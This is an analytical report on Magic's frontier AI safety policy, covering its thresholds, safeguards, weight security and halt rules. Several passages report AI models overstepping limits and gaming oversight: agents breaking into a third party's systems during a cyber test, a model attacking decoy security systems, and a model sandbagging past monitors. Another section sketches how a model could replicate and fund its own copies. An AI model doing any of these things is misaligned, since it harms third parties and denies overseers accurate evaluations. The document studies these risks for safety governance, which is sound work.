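Developers can test models earlier with benchmarks such as MLE-bench and RE-Bench, which give an AI agent machine-learning engineering tasks and score the results. These have the same weakness as coding contests, though to a lesser degree. Someone has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as a good answer, whereas a senior researcher spends much of their time deciding what is worth trying. "Effectively replace" is also vague, since it could mean that the model does the job alone or that one researcher with the model does the work of five. Magic doesn't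 specify a cost or an amount of supervision either.

Other companies specify the job that AI would have to automate. Anthropic's lower threshold is full automation of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and Google DeepMind's higher one is full automation of any team at Google that works on improving AI, at a comparable cost. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which came out of a workshop of 20 experts, also sets two thresholds and gives measurable indicators for them, whereas Magic has a single, high threshold.

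According to Anthropic, models were still below that level in mid-2026. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, the company judged the model to be "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. It also found that the model did not meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is worded much like Magic's. Anthropic was judging its own product, and it has released stronger models since. But its staff work with the model every day, so their judgment of whether it could replace them is better evidence than any benchmark.

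### A red line across the company's own goal

A company can train its model to refuse questions about weapons and still sell a coding product. Magic can't do the same with AI R&D, because it set out to build an automated researcher and would reach this red line if it succeeded.

The red line is more workable if it means that Magic must stop and show that it can control such a model before using it further, because a ban on ever having one would contradict the company's mission. This reading fits the worst case in the policy, a pause until Magic has mitigated or contained the danger, but it leaves unclear what "contained" means. Even if Magic kept the weights secure and sold nothing, the model would still be speeding up AI research inside the company, which is the danger Magic named. To contain that danger, Magic would need rules on how much research the model does, on what subjects, and how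 much of it people must check, and the 2024 text has none.

Magic is counting on automated researchers to help solve alignment, so the model that crosses the threshold is also the tool it expects to need to make such models safe. This position is coherent, but it gives the company a strong reason to continue when the policy may require it to pause. Magic would find that pressure easier to resist if outside experts had agreed on the test before the model existed.

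The overlap gives outsiders one useful check. If Magic told investors or customers that its model did the work of senior researchers, it could hardly claim in a safety evaluation that the model was well below the red line.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Magic's third level describes a model that could commit cybercrime to keep itself running and spend the proceeds on "arbitrarily many replicas of itself". The test assumes that the model has access to its own weights and that someone has prompted it to try. Evaluators therefore don't have to show that the model could steal its weights or would try to escape unprompted.

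This test needs no comparison group because no human is being helped. The evaluator can divide the task into steps, such as earning money, renting servers and starting a working copy, and test each one in a sandbox, a closed environment that imitates the outside world. Scoring only complete runs would hide partial ability. A model that manages each of five steps 80% of the time finishes the whole chain only 33% of the time, and one that always fails a single step scores zero, even though a developer could fix that step in an afternoon. Evaluators can do the difficult step for the model and test the rest, which makes the test easier to pass and so more useful as an early warning.

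"Arbitrarily many" is harder to test, because it depends on the model's finances and on how the world responds. Suppose a copy costs $3,000 a month to run and earns $3,600, and a new copy costs $1,200 to set up. Each copy can pay for half a new one every month, so a single copy becomes about 130 in a year. If cloud companies and the police shut down 40% of the copies each month, there would be about three after a year. At 60%, the population would shrink. Testers can estimate the earnings and costs in a sandbox, but the rate of shutdowns is mostly a guess, and Magic's wording doesn't mention efforts to stop the copies.

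Read literally, the reference to cybercrime also makes the level too narrow. A model that supported itself through honest freelance programming could replicate just as well, so an evaluator should count it as reaching the level.

Public evidence on replication is thinner than for the other threats. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) included self-replication in its tests across seven areas of risk, but its results are too old to show where a model released in late 2026 stands. In the version of its framework that METR quotes, OpenAI lists autonomous replication as a research category, which means it studies the danger but hasn't set a threshold for it. Of the abilities that replication requires, cyber ability has the best evidence, and GPT-6 Astra appears to be strong in it. That doesn't show that the model could also run a business, hide from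 the authorities and pay for its servers, so how close the best models are to this line is unknown.

### Biological weapons assistance

Magic's biological level has two thresholds. A model meets the lower one if it gives expert-level guidance that makes biological weapons easier to develop or more severe. It meets the higher one if it could enable a non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert to make a novel threat. Magic doesn't explain how the two relate. A model could meet the lower threshold by giving good technical advice to someone who could never act on it, so the higher threshold is probably the intended one, and the lower one an introduction to it.

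No responsible evaluator can test the high bar directly, since that would mean helping someone make the weapon, so developers infer the answer from safer measurements. Some compare a model's answers to specialist questions with those of human experts. Others run uplift trials, which compare how well people do with and without the model on a harmless or purely written stand-in for the real task. METR notes that Anthropic used both methods for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Uplift trials measure the danger more directly, because they test what people can do with the model's help rather than how well the model answers questions. But a good written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out in a laboratory, and failures there may be what stops most amateurs.

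Magic again omits the baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal for biology because so much of the science is public. Amazon's threshold, by contrast, requires help beyond other publicly available research and tools. Magic also doesn't define "non-expert", although a biology graduate and someone who left school at sixteen would produce very different results in a trial.

Anthropic's published judgments come closest to Magic's two cases, because Anthropic also separates known weapons from novel ones. In its June 2026 system card, it treats Claude Mythos 5 as having the capabilities in its category for known chemical and biological weapons, but as below its threshold for novel ones. It calls the second judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models and believes Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same classifications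 for Claude Opus 5 in July.

Treating a model as having a capability is partly a precaution, so it doesn't prove that a novice could make a pandemic agent with the model's help. But a Magic model of similar ability would need the safeguards for this threat unless Magic had good evidence that it was less dangerous. The best models are close enough to the line for the novel-threat case that their developer is unsure whether they cross it.

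### What the list leaves out

Magic's list omits chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons and large-scale persuasion, and Stelling and colleagues note that it gives no reason. Short lists are normal, since nine of the twelve companies they studied monitor between two and four areas. Omitting persuasion is defensible for a company whose models write code, although Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for it and the European Union's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. Magic's list is unusual in giving replication its own danger level.

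Deception by the model is a more serious omission for a company building autonomous coding agents. Magic's levels all concern what a model can do, or what someone can do with its help, but not what it might do unasked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes an incident in which AI agents broke into a third party's systems while taking a cyber evaluation.

OpenAI then built a test with decoy targets to find out whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was very hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra is the more capable attacker, so a capability test alone would have ranked it as the greater danger and missed Sol's behavior. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in such tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

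Deception can also make the other evaluations unreliable, because a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without being caught by the company's monitors when testers pushed it to evade them. OpenAI had to ask for this behavior, and its other tests found Astra better aligned than Sol. But a model that did this unprompted could appear to be below all four of Magic's red lines. Magic's evaluators would need to check for sandbagging before relying on a low score for any of the threats, even if Magic never adds deception to the list.

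## Applying the safeguards and the halt

Magic's promises to limit what people can do with a dangerous model, to protect its weights and to halt development differ in how firm they are and when Magic must keep them.

| Promise | Firmness | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | "Will", but as an example of what Magic "might" do | Before wide use, if the evaluations find danger |
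| Monitor the model's outputs | "May" | Before wide use, if the evaluations find danger |
| Publish the full list of deployment safeguards | "Will" | By the time Magic finishes implementing the policy |
| Harden weights and code, restrict staff access | "Will" | When Magic sees evidence that a model is proficient at a named threat |
| Halt because evaluations are missing | "Will" | When a model passes the coding threshold |
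| Delay or pause because of danger | "In the worst case" | After a model passes a red line |

### Limits on what users can do

Magic gives two examples of deployment safeguards, which limit what a model will do for its users. It will train its models to refuse requests for help in causing harm, such as writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. It may also check the models' answers with classifiers, programs that judge whether a piece of text is dangerous. But the passage that METR quotes describes both as measures Magic "might employ", so even the refusal training is not a firm commitment. Magic firmly promises only that some deployment safeguards will be in place before a dangerous model goes into wide use. It expects to need other kinds as well.

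Magic doesn't define "wide use". Even a sale to ten large companies could count, because those companies could employ thousands of programmers. Anyone applying the policy should treat any use outside Magic as wide unless Magic has vetted the individual users.

A strict rule against writing exploits would drive away some of a programming tool's customers, because security engineers write exploits to check that a flaw is real and that a repair works. But an attacker can ask for the same code in the same words, so a loose rule would help attackers who claim to be defenders. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR quotes, allows the company to give trusted users a model with fewer safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and logs, offer equivalent protection. Magic could do the same, but its policy doesn't mention this option.

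Refusals also need monitoring as a backup. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for a working exploit and an attacker tries 200 different phrasings. If the attempts are independent, the attacker gets at least one exploit with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A classifier that blocks 95% of the dangerous answers would cut that to about 10%. The classifier helps less if phrasings that fool the model also tend to fool the classifier. But a company that monitors requests can close the account long before the 200th attempt.

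Magic sets no such figures. Stelling and colleagues suggest it could easily do so, for example by requiring a certain refusal rate on a fixed set of requests. They also find no process for showing that the safeguards are sufficient. Amazon, by contrast, promises to retest its models after adding safeguards. Magic's evaluators could do this by repeating whichever test crossed the red line, this time with the safeguards on and skilled testers trying to get around them.

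Magic says only that automated detection "may also apply" to use inside the company. This is a serious gap for AI R&D, where the danger comes largely from the developer's own use of the model. Google DeepMind requires an internal review before wide in-house use of a model that has reached one of its AI R&D levels.

### Protecting the weights

Magic acknowledges that refusals and monitoring work only while it controls every copy of the weights. A thief can run the model on other computers without Magic's classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. A model trained to refuse usually still has the dangerous capabilities, although Magic describes deployment safeguards as a way to "disable" them.

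Theft also saves the attacker nearly all the cost of making the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND based partly on interviews with security and AI experts, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas running a model like it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, its basic design, but might be able to work that out from the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

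Magic says its security measures follow RAND's recommendations, though it cites the title of RAND's 2023 interim report. Magic promises to harden its security around weights and code, and to restrict which staff can access them and its training systems. It aims to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and "eventually" for state attackers too.

RAND's final report sets out five security levels, which help to show how much this would involve.

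| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encryption, multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
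| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, eight independent layers |

Magic doesn't name one of RAND's security levels, but its aim for non-state attackers corresponds roughly to level 3, and protection from states would mean level 4 or 5. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The protection from states that Magic plans to reach "eventually" could therefore take many years.

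The two measures Magic lists are also only a small part of level 3. RAND's version includes guarded data centers, checks on suppliers, a program against insider threats and regular attempts by outside experts to break in. RAND warns that spending more on one kind of protection doesn't make up for a gap in another. Strict controls on the main copy of the weights achieve little if a forgotten copy sits on a poorly protected server. Magic may well do more than it lists, but a reviewer should look for all the level 3 measures.

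RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on no more than the low tens. With 47 employees, Magic could meet that limit without much trouble. Staffing the defenses would be harder, since even level 2 calls for qualified security people to be available at all times. A small company may also have the same engineer train the model, run the servers and hold the keys, which makes that engineer's work hard to check.

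### Security that comes after the model

Magic has to introduce these measures "if and when" it observes evidence that its models are proficient at one of the four threats. By then, the weights will probably have been worth stealing since before training ended. The evidence would normally come from the dangerous-capability evaluations, which Magic may not have written until after the model passed the coding threshold. The model could therefore spend months under ordinary security while the company finds out how dangerous it is.

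Halting development doesn't solve this, because the weights are just as easy to steal while nobody is training them. If the evaluations take a long time to write, a halt even leaves the weights exposed for longer. Magic can add refusals late and still protect against misuse by future users, but it can't recall a stolen copy.

A company also can't build strong security in a few days. RAND recommends getting each security level working well before investing in the next, and says some of the most demanding measures may take years. It advises organizations that need several levels quickly to start the slow work early, alongside the basics.

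There is a reasonable case for waiting, since strong security is expensive and slows research, and a small company shouldn't have to apply it to a harmless model. Magic also has a commercial reason to protect its weights whatever the policy requires. RAND accepts that security can depend on each model's assessed risk, but adds that developers may need to apply it by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. That description fits a Magic model that has passed the coding threshold and is waiting for its evaluations.

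Other developers tie security to earlier signs of risk. Microsoft promises baseline protection for any model that triggers its first screening. The version of OpenAI's policy that METR quotes requires extra controls during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach its highest danger level.

Magic's wording leaves some room to act earlier. It refers to "evidence", which need not mean a finished evaluation, and "proficient" sounds like a lower standard than a red line. If an engineer sees a partly trained model find serious flaws in real software, Magic has evidence of proficiency at cyberoffense, and the security measures are due. A coding score of 51% is much weaker evidence, because many freely available models now score higher. Magic should still move the weights to restricted storage on that evidence, since doing so takes little effort.

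### What happens when a model passes the threshold

Magic's engineers run the coding benchmarks, "potentially" with outside advisers, and must tell the leadership and the board at once if a model passes a threshold. Passing on either the public or the private benchmarks is enough, although the reporting rule refers to thresholds on "the public and private benchmarks", which could suggest that a model has to pass both.

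Magic then has to begin running its dangerous-capability evaluations. This instruction, which Stelling and colleagues quote, means the policy can't be read as letting Magic write the tests without running them on the model in question.

If the evaluations aren't ready, Magic must halt "further model development" until they are ready to run, even if there are no results yet. But the trigger also requires Magic to add planned safeguards to its policy, and to specify which ones each level of danger would require, before any "substantial further model development". So having the tests ready is not enough to restart substantial development. The expanded policy must also include rules for testing during training, but only for future models.

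Magic doesn't define "further" or "substantial further" development, and the difference could matter a great deal. A new large training run is obviously substantial. So is reinforcement learning on the model that passed, since a small amount can greatly improve a model's performance. Magic could more plausibly argue that "substantial" excludes minor bug fixes, or experiments on models far too small to be dangerous. New tools are harder to classify, since they can make a model much more capable without changing its weights.

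A workable test is whether an activity could make the model, or its successor, noticeably more capable. Under this test, the halt would stop larger training runs, further training and new agent tools, but allow maintenance and safety research. It would need one exception, for retraining a model so that it stops refusing requests. Evaluators often have to do this to measure what a thief could do with the model, and METR describes it as a normal part of thorough testing. Without the exception, the halt would forbid work that Magic needs to do to end it.

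The halt doesn't clearly forbid Magic's staff from using the model either. Magic could stop training it and still have it write most of the code for the next model. That would defeat much of the halt's purpose, so during a halt Magic should let people use the model only for testing and safety work.

### When a pause is the worst case

Once a model passes a red line, Magic must adopt safeguards, but it has to delay or pause development only "in the worst case". Magic doesn't define the worst case, so a company under commercial pressure could decide that its own situation never qualifies.

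Stelling and colleagues give Magic 25% for its commitment to pause development. They credit its clear commitment to halt if evaluations are missing, but find no explicit threshold for the pause and no account of what would count as enough mitigation or containment. Google DeepMind gets 10% on the same criterion, so Magic's promise is vague but not unusually weak.

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a simpler rule. It must restrict deployment if it can't reach the required level of deployment safeguards, and pause work on the model's capabilities if it can't reach the required level of security. Magic's "worst case" makes most sense if it also means that a model has passed a red line before the safeguards it needs are in place. This reading also fits the Seoul commitments, in which Magic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risk below an intolerable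 level.

Magic has no rule for withdrawing a model that customers already use. METR lists Magic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but not among the nine with conditions for halting deployment. Leaving Magic off the second list is slightly harsh, because it does promise not to widely deploy a dangerous model without safeguards. But a model could pass a red line after its release, for instance when someone finds a better way to prompt it. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR quotes, requires Anthropic to replace such a model with a less capable one if it can't protect the model in time.

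### Who can lift a halt or change the rules

Magic's policy does not specify who can lift a halt. The engineers report the score, an internal team writes the evaluations, and the leadership and the board are informed, but none of them is assigned to decide whether the evaluations are "adequate" or a danger is "contained". In practice the decision would probably fall to the chief executive, who also has the most to lose from a long delay. Other companies name a decision-maker. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision after advice from an internal safety group, and Cohere gives the decision to its chief scientist.

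The board is the best candidate at Magic to decide when to lift a halt, because it already has to approve changes to the benchmarks and the threshold. Lifting a halt too early would have much the same effect as raising the threshold, so it makes little sense to let a less senior group lift one.

Outside advisers give the board input on changes to the threshold and the benchmarks, but they can't veto them. Magic doesn't promise to choose advisers without a financial interest in the company or to publish their advice. The amendment rule covers only these changes. It doesn't require the board's approval to rewrite a red line or the halt itself, though that could weaken the policy more.

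Magic also doesn't promise to announce a change before it takes effect. Anthropic promises to publish each new version before it takes effect and to keep a log of the differences. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Magic also commits to little outside review. Experts help design the evaluations, but Magic doesn't promise to let anyone outside the company repeat them or check the safeguards. Nor does it commit to publishing the results or telling a government that a model has passed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues also find no mention of an internal audit, or of anyone whose job is to challenge management on risk. A designated staff member reports to the board each quarter on the policy's progress and the latest benchmark scores. The report doesn't have to cover the state of security, which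 the board would need to know before deciding whether to lift a halt.

### A run that finishes at 56%

Suppose Magic finishes a training run on Monday 1 March 2027 and has no dangerous-capability evaluations ready. The next day its engineers test the model on 400 LiveCodeBench problems, and it scores 56%. The 95% interval runs from about 51% to 61%, so it would be hard to dispute that the model has passed the threshold.

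The engineers tell the leadership and the board that day, without waiting for the quarterly report. The halt begins at once, so Magic cancels the reinforcement learning it had planned for the following week and stops training the model's successor. It can keep selling an older model that scored 45%. On a literal reading of the policy, Magic doesn't yet have to do anything about security, because nobody has evidence that the new model is dangerous. A careful company would still move the weights to restricted storage that week and limit access to the few people who need it for testing.

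In April an executive proposes raising the threshold to 80%, pointing out that people can already download models that score higher. This is a serious argument, and the board should have considered it a year earlier. However, the amendment rule requires public evidence that such models are safe to spread, and their availability isn't enough. Magic doesn't say whether a new threshold can end a halt that has already begun. The board should apply any change only to later runs, since otherwise it could cancel any halt by raising the threshold above the latest score.

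The evaluations are ready on 14 June. If the halt depends only on them, Magic can resume training that day, after 15 weeks. If Magic must also add its planned safeguards to the policy, as the trigger requires, it cannot resume until it finishes them on 28 June.

Most models at this level would probably be below every red line, and Magic could then continue. But this one is unusually good at reading very large codebases. On 19 July the evaluators report that it cuts an expert's cost of finding new flaws twelvefold compared with working without AI, which exceeds Magic's tenfold threshold if the threshold uses the same baseline. The security measures are now clearly due, 20 weeks after the weights were finished, and Magic's engineers estimate that they need another six months to protect the weights from criminal groups.

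Magic's leadership could decide that this isn't the worst case, keep the model off the market and keep training its successor while the security work continues. If the policy requires a pause whenever a model has passed a red line without the necessary safeguards, Magic must pause again until about 17 January 2028.

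## Checking from outside whether the threshold has been reached

Magic's engineers have to report a score above 50% to the leadership and the board, but Magic hasn't promised to tell anyone else. Outsiders have to rely on research posts, product pages, job adverts and other companies' announcements. Judging by these, Magic's models were almost certainly below the threshold in 2024. It is much less certain that they are still below it in late 2026, because Magic has described a model that could probably exceed it.

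### Magic's record since 2023

Magic's first model, LTM-1 (short for Long-Term Memory), could take in 5 million tokens at once. According to LLM Reference, a website that tracks AI models, Magic used it in an early-access coding product but didn't offer it as a public service to other developers.

Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (August 2024) introduced LTM-2-mini, which could take in 100 million tokens, or about 10 million lines of code. Magic then had 23 employees and 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and was training a larger LTM-2. It had hired OpenAI's former supercomputing lead, Ben Chess, and was looking for a head of security. Google Cloud announced that it would build two supercomputers for Magic. Magic had raised $515 million in total, but the news site The Decoder reported $465 million, so anyone compiling these figures should check press reports against the company's own page.

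Magic published little about its models for the next two years. Then Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) described four generations, V2 to V5.

| Date | Event | When outsiders could know |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Magic announces LTM-1 | At once |
| August 2024 | Magic announces LTM-2-mini and new funding | At once |
| Late 2024 | Magic trains V2, a small model | September 2026 |
| February 2025 | Magic joins the Seoul commitments | At once |
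| Early 2026 | Magic trains V3 | September 2026 |
| July 2026 | Magic trains V4 | September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Magic reports on V5 and plans a new version of its policy | At once |

The last column matters most for checking the trigger, because V2 existed for nearly two years before Magic described it in this post, and V4 for about two months. Trackers don't supply the missing information. On 1 December 2026, LLM Reference still listed LTM-2-mini as Magic's latest model, because it counts dated releases and Magic hasn't released V2 to V5. It also lists coding scores as a strength of Magic's models while grading their coding "unknown".

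Magic seems to be an active research company with no product on public sale. In June 2026 superfreshai, a directory of AI tools, found no price list, customer page or sign-up page on Magic's website. Magic's job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Pre-training Systems* offers up to $550,000 a year to engineers who can build the infrastructure for training its models. The September post ends by looking forward to "releasing the thing".

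### The models of 2024

Neither of Magic's two research posts gives a LiveCodeBench score. In the 2024 post, Magic mainly tested memory. It filled a model's input with pairs of random strings and asked the model to follow a chain from one string to the next. With 100 million tokens of input, the model got 85% to 95% right, depending on the length of the chain. This was a striking result for such a long input, but the task has little to do with solving the contest problems in LiveCodeBench.

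Magic offered two demonstrations of a prototype's programming. The prototype built a calculator with a framework it had seen only in its input, and it added a password-strength meter to an open-source project without human help. Magic conceded that the prototype's coding was "not good enough yet" and that the model was several orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models. The best public model was then scoring just under 50%, so a far smaller one had practically no chance of reaching the threshold.

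V2 was probably below the threshold too. It was small, and Magic says its early attempts to train at larger scale "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". The post doesn't mention the large LTM-2 that was in training in August 2024, but these failures may explain why Magic never announced it.

### How good V5 is

Magic mostly reports how well V5 predicts unseen text, measured in bits per byte (lower is better). On this measure V5, whose largest run cost about $4 million, beats all open base models, meaning models that have only been through pre-training. That result doesn't translate directly into a coding score, but the short reinforcement-learning run in mathematics gives a better indication.

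After that run, V5 solved 72% of 400 private competition problems that Magic considers harder than the AIME. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%, Kimi K3 75% and GLM-5.3 45%, and those three all score above 80% on LiveCodeBench. The gap between V5 and DeepSeek is barely larger than chance would produce on 400 problems, but the 27-point gap between V5 and GLM-5.3 is far too large to be chance. Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Thinking-1 also does well at both coding and competition math, roughly matching DeepSeek on LiveCodeBench and scoring 97.0% on the 2025 AIME.

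The comparison favours V5 in one way, because V5 had just practised mathematics while the other models had trained for many kinds of work. A model can also be good at mathematics and still fail to write a complete working program. But Magic chose V5's training data with coding and AI research in mind, and the same kind of practice suits programming problems. V5 could very likely pass 50% after a short period of programming practice. Magic hasn't said whether it gave V5 that practice, or what V5 scored on LiveCodeBench. It should know the score, because the policy requires regular tests on coding benchmarks.

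Magic's figures also allow a rough guess at when a model could first have crossed the threshold. They give each model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and how efficiently its methods used that compute, relative to V2. Multiplying the two puts all the models on one scale.

| Model | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Efficiency relative to V2 | Adjusted compute (V2 = 1) |
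|---|---|---|---|
| V2, late 2024 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |
| V3, early 2026 | 3.85 | 1.9 | 10 |
| V4, July 2026 | 1.91 | 21 | 55 |
| V5, September 2026 | 1.63 | 505 | 1,140 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.95 | 10 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 | 5.6 | 75 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.60 | 24 | 220 |

V4 falls between Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a Magic model could plausibly have passed 50% by July 2026 if it had enough reinforcement learning. V3 is harder to judge. The scale measures only the quality of pre-training, and later training matters a lot. Nemotron has almost three times DeepSeek's adjusted compute, yet it solved only 27% of Magic's mathematics problems. Magic suspects that Nemotron's later training was weaker.

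### The private benchmarks and the AI R&D red line

A model can also meet the trigger by beating the best public models on Magic's private benchmarks. The September post includes a private test on code from Magic's own codebase and codebases it acquired from other start-ups. V5 needs 0.194 bits per byte to predict this code, and DeepSeek V4 Pro needs 0.202.

V5 beats some public models on private code, but this probably doesn't meet the trigger. The comparison measures how well models predict code, not whether they can complete software tasks. It also covers only open base models, which rules out Claude and GPT. V5's lead is about 4% in bits per byte, although Magic estimates that DeepSeek would need 48 times as much compute as V5 to predict this code equally well. Magic hasn't published the margin its trigger requires, so an outsider can't tell whether either figure would meet it.

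The post is also relevant to the AI R&D red line, which concerns a model that greatly speeds up the growth of effective compute. Magic's efficiency grew 505-fold in under two years, and 24-fold between V4 and V5 alone. Magic attributes this to tens of changes in model design, training methods and data, but doesn't say how much of the work AI did. Growth this fast is a good reason to ask, though the figures would be the same whether people or models had found the improvements.

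### Models built on someone else's weights

Magic could also have crossed the threshold without training its own base model, by further training a downloadable model that already scores above 50%.

There is no sign that V5 was built this way. Magic describes its own pre-training in detail and says its reinforcement learning starts directly from its base model, without distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). It did use Kimi K3 to write worked solutions, but only for tests that measure V5. Steinberger's commitment to in-house models, which he explained to Sequoia Capital, also makes a borrowed base less likely.

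Still, a reader applying the policy needs to know whether the trigger covers a model that Magic only partly trained, because a company short of money or time might decide to build on another developer's model. The public trigger doesn't require Magic to have done all the training. If Magic trained Kimi K3 further on its own data and the resulting model scored 88%, the literal conditions would be met.

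Magic could object that the model scored above 50% before the company modified it, and that criminals could already download the original. This is a reasonable argument for lighter evaluations, such as running the same tests on the original and modified models and concentrating on the differences. But it's a weak reason to exempt the model altogether, because further training can add dangerous skills. With such an exemption, a company that always started from a downloaded model would never have to evaluate anything, however capable its products became.

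If Magic only connected an unmodified downloaded model to its own tools, there would be no training run, so the duty to write evaluations probably wouldn't begin. The engineers' broader duty to alert the board would still apply if the model and tools together scored above 50%.

If Magic built its model from borrowed weights, it would be easier for an outsider to tell whether the model had reached the threshold. The original model's score is usually public, so anyone who knew which model Magic had started from could be nearly certain that Magic's model scored above 50%. It would be harder to find out that Magic had borrowed the weights.

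### What the missing document shows

If Magic had crossed the threshold, the most obvious public sign would be the expanded policy it would then have to produce. METR linked to Magic's policy in its first comparison of company policies in 2024, and to the same web address in March 2025. The December 2025 edition of the comparison still cites the original text and quotes no expanded version.

METR collects the kind of passage that an expanded policy would contain, so the absence of one from Magic is good evidence that Magic hadn't published an expanded policy by then. It's weak evidence about whether Magic has kept its promise, because METR compares published documents and doesn't inspect companies' private ones. The December edition also came out before V3, V4 and V5, the only models in Magic's account with a realistic chance of having crossed the threshold. Magic probably didn't need an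 expanded policy for the models it had in 2025.

The text of a page can change while its link stays the same, so a careful checker would compare saved copies from different dates.

The best later evidence is a footnote to the September 2026 post, where Magic says it plans to release an updated policy covering "deployment gates", safety requirements during reinforcement learning, and its approach to alignment research. This suggests there was no expanded public version on 8 September, though Magic may have had a private draft.

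Stelling and colleagues score companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which concern what each document commits the company to do. Outsiders can't tell from these scores whether a company has reached its threshold, keeps its promises, or does careful work in private.

The law is unlikely to require Magic to disclose soon whether it has reached the threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and V3, the largest training run in Magic's post, used about 4% of that.

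### Why silence doesn't show a breach

The public record fits three explanations. Magic's models may never have crossed the threshold. If one did, Magic may have written the evaluations privately, or it may have ignored its duty to write them.

Magic's silence does little to separate the three possibilities. Suppose an observer starts out 60% confident that no model has crossed the threshold, 25% that one has and Magic did the required work privately, and 15% that one has and Magic ignored the duty. Suppose also that the chance of seeing no published evaluations is 100% in the first case, 70% in the second and 95% in the third. After seeing no published evaluations, the observer should move to about 65%, 19% and 16%. These numbers are invented, but silence would be similarly uninformative with most other numbers, because a company that has kept its promise has no duty to publish the results.

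A reliable LiveCodeBench score would help much more. If V5 turned out to have scored 70% in September, that would rule out the first explanation. But it wouldn't show whether Magic had done the work, which would require a different kind of evidence.

To show that no model had crossed the threshold, Magic would have to publish a score for each training run, with the date, the problems and the reasoning budget. A single low score wouldn't be enough, because a model from another run, or the same model with a larger reasoning budget, might have crossed it.

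Magic could show that it had done the work privately by releasing evaluation reports dated before its next substantial training run. Confirmation from an outside evaluator would make the dates more credible. Job adverts for people to test models for cyberattack or biological skills would be weaker evidence, because a company can advertise a job and never fill it.

Evidence that Magic had ignored the duty would probably have to come from inside the company. The clearest evidence would be a report to the board showing a score above 50%, together with records showing that training continued without evaluations. Staff could disclose these documents, or they could emerge in a lawsuit. The training schedule alone wouldn't reveal a breach or a halt. Magic says it did a full-scale run "every few months", so a 15-week halt could look like an ordinary gap between runs.

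A product release is the most likely way for outsiders to learn a model's score, since anyone with access could then run LiveCodeBench. If a new Magic model went on sale in March 2027 and scored 80%, some training run must have ended above the threshold before then, unless Magic had used downloaded weights without training them further. Outsiders could fairly ask Magic when that run ended, when the evaluations were ready and what training it did in between.

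The same dates would help readers of an updated policy. If it includes finished evaluations for the four threats and the dates when Magic first ran them, outsiders can compare those dates with the training runs. Deployment gates for future models would also be useful, but they wouldn't show whether V5 had already triggered the duty.

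## Judging whether the promise constrains the company

A promise constrains a company only if it makes the company do something burdensome that it would otherwise have avoided. Nobody outside Magic knows whether it has faced that choice, so any judgment has to rest on the policy's wording, the incentives it creates, and how other companies behaved when their promises became hard to keep.

### The case for a promise that waits

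Thorough danger tests are expensive, and testers learn very little from running them on a weak model. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a model policy for companies well behind the leaders, therefore calls for low-cost evaluations immediately and more thorough ones once the company's models catch up. Similarly, in the passage METR quotes, G42 presumes that one of its models is below a danger threshold if it scores lower than an outside model that testers have already found to be definitely below that threshold.

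These tests are expensive for a company of Magic's size. A cyberoffense trial with three groups of experts, like the one described earlier, would cost about $1.2 million, and a faithful trial of Magic's malicious-undergraduate example would need $10 million of compute. Magic's largest training run for V5 cost about $4 million. If Magic had run full tests on every generation since V2, it could have spent more on testing its models than on training them. The tests of V2 would almost certainly have found nothing.

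This is a good reason to delay the expensive tests, but not all tests for dangerous capabilities. Automatically scored security challenges cost little to run, and METR wants companies in this position to start with cheap tests like these. Magic promised only coding benchmarks.

A company can also promise a halt more easily before it has anything to halt. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, describes the core of frontier safety policies as setting in advance the conditions under which continuing without more protection would be too dangerous. In 2024 Magic had no frontier model to sell, so it could accept a halt without giving up much right away. The same promise would be much harder to make if Magic had a finished model, impatient investors and a rival about to release something.

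Small companies may not have long to agree on a policy. DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 for less than $6 million, and the model beat leading models on several benchmarks. Pistillo sees this as a sign that more companies can now reach the frontier. Magic went from V4 to V5 in about two months. A company moving that fast could easily finish a dangerous model before agreeing on a policy, so there is some value in already having a policy.

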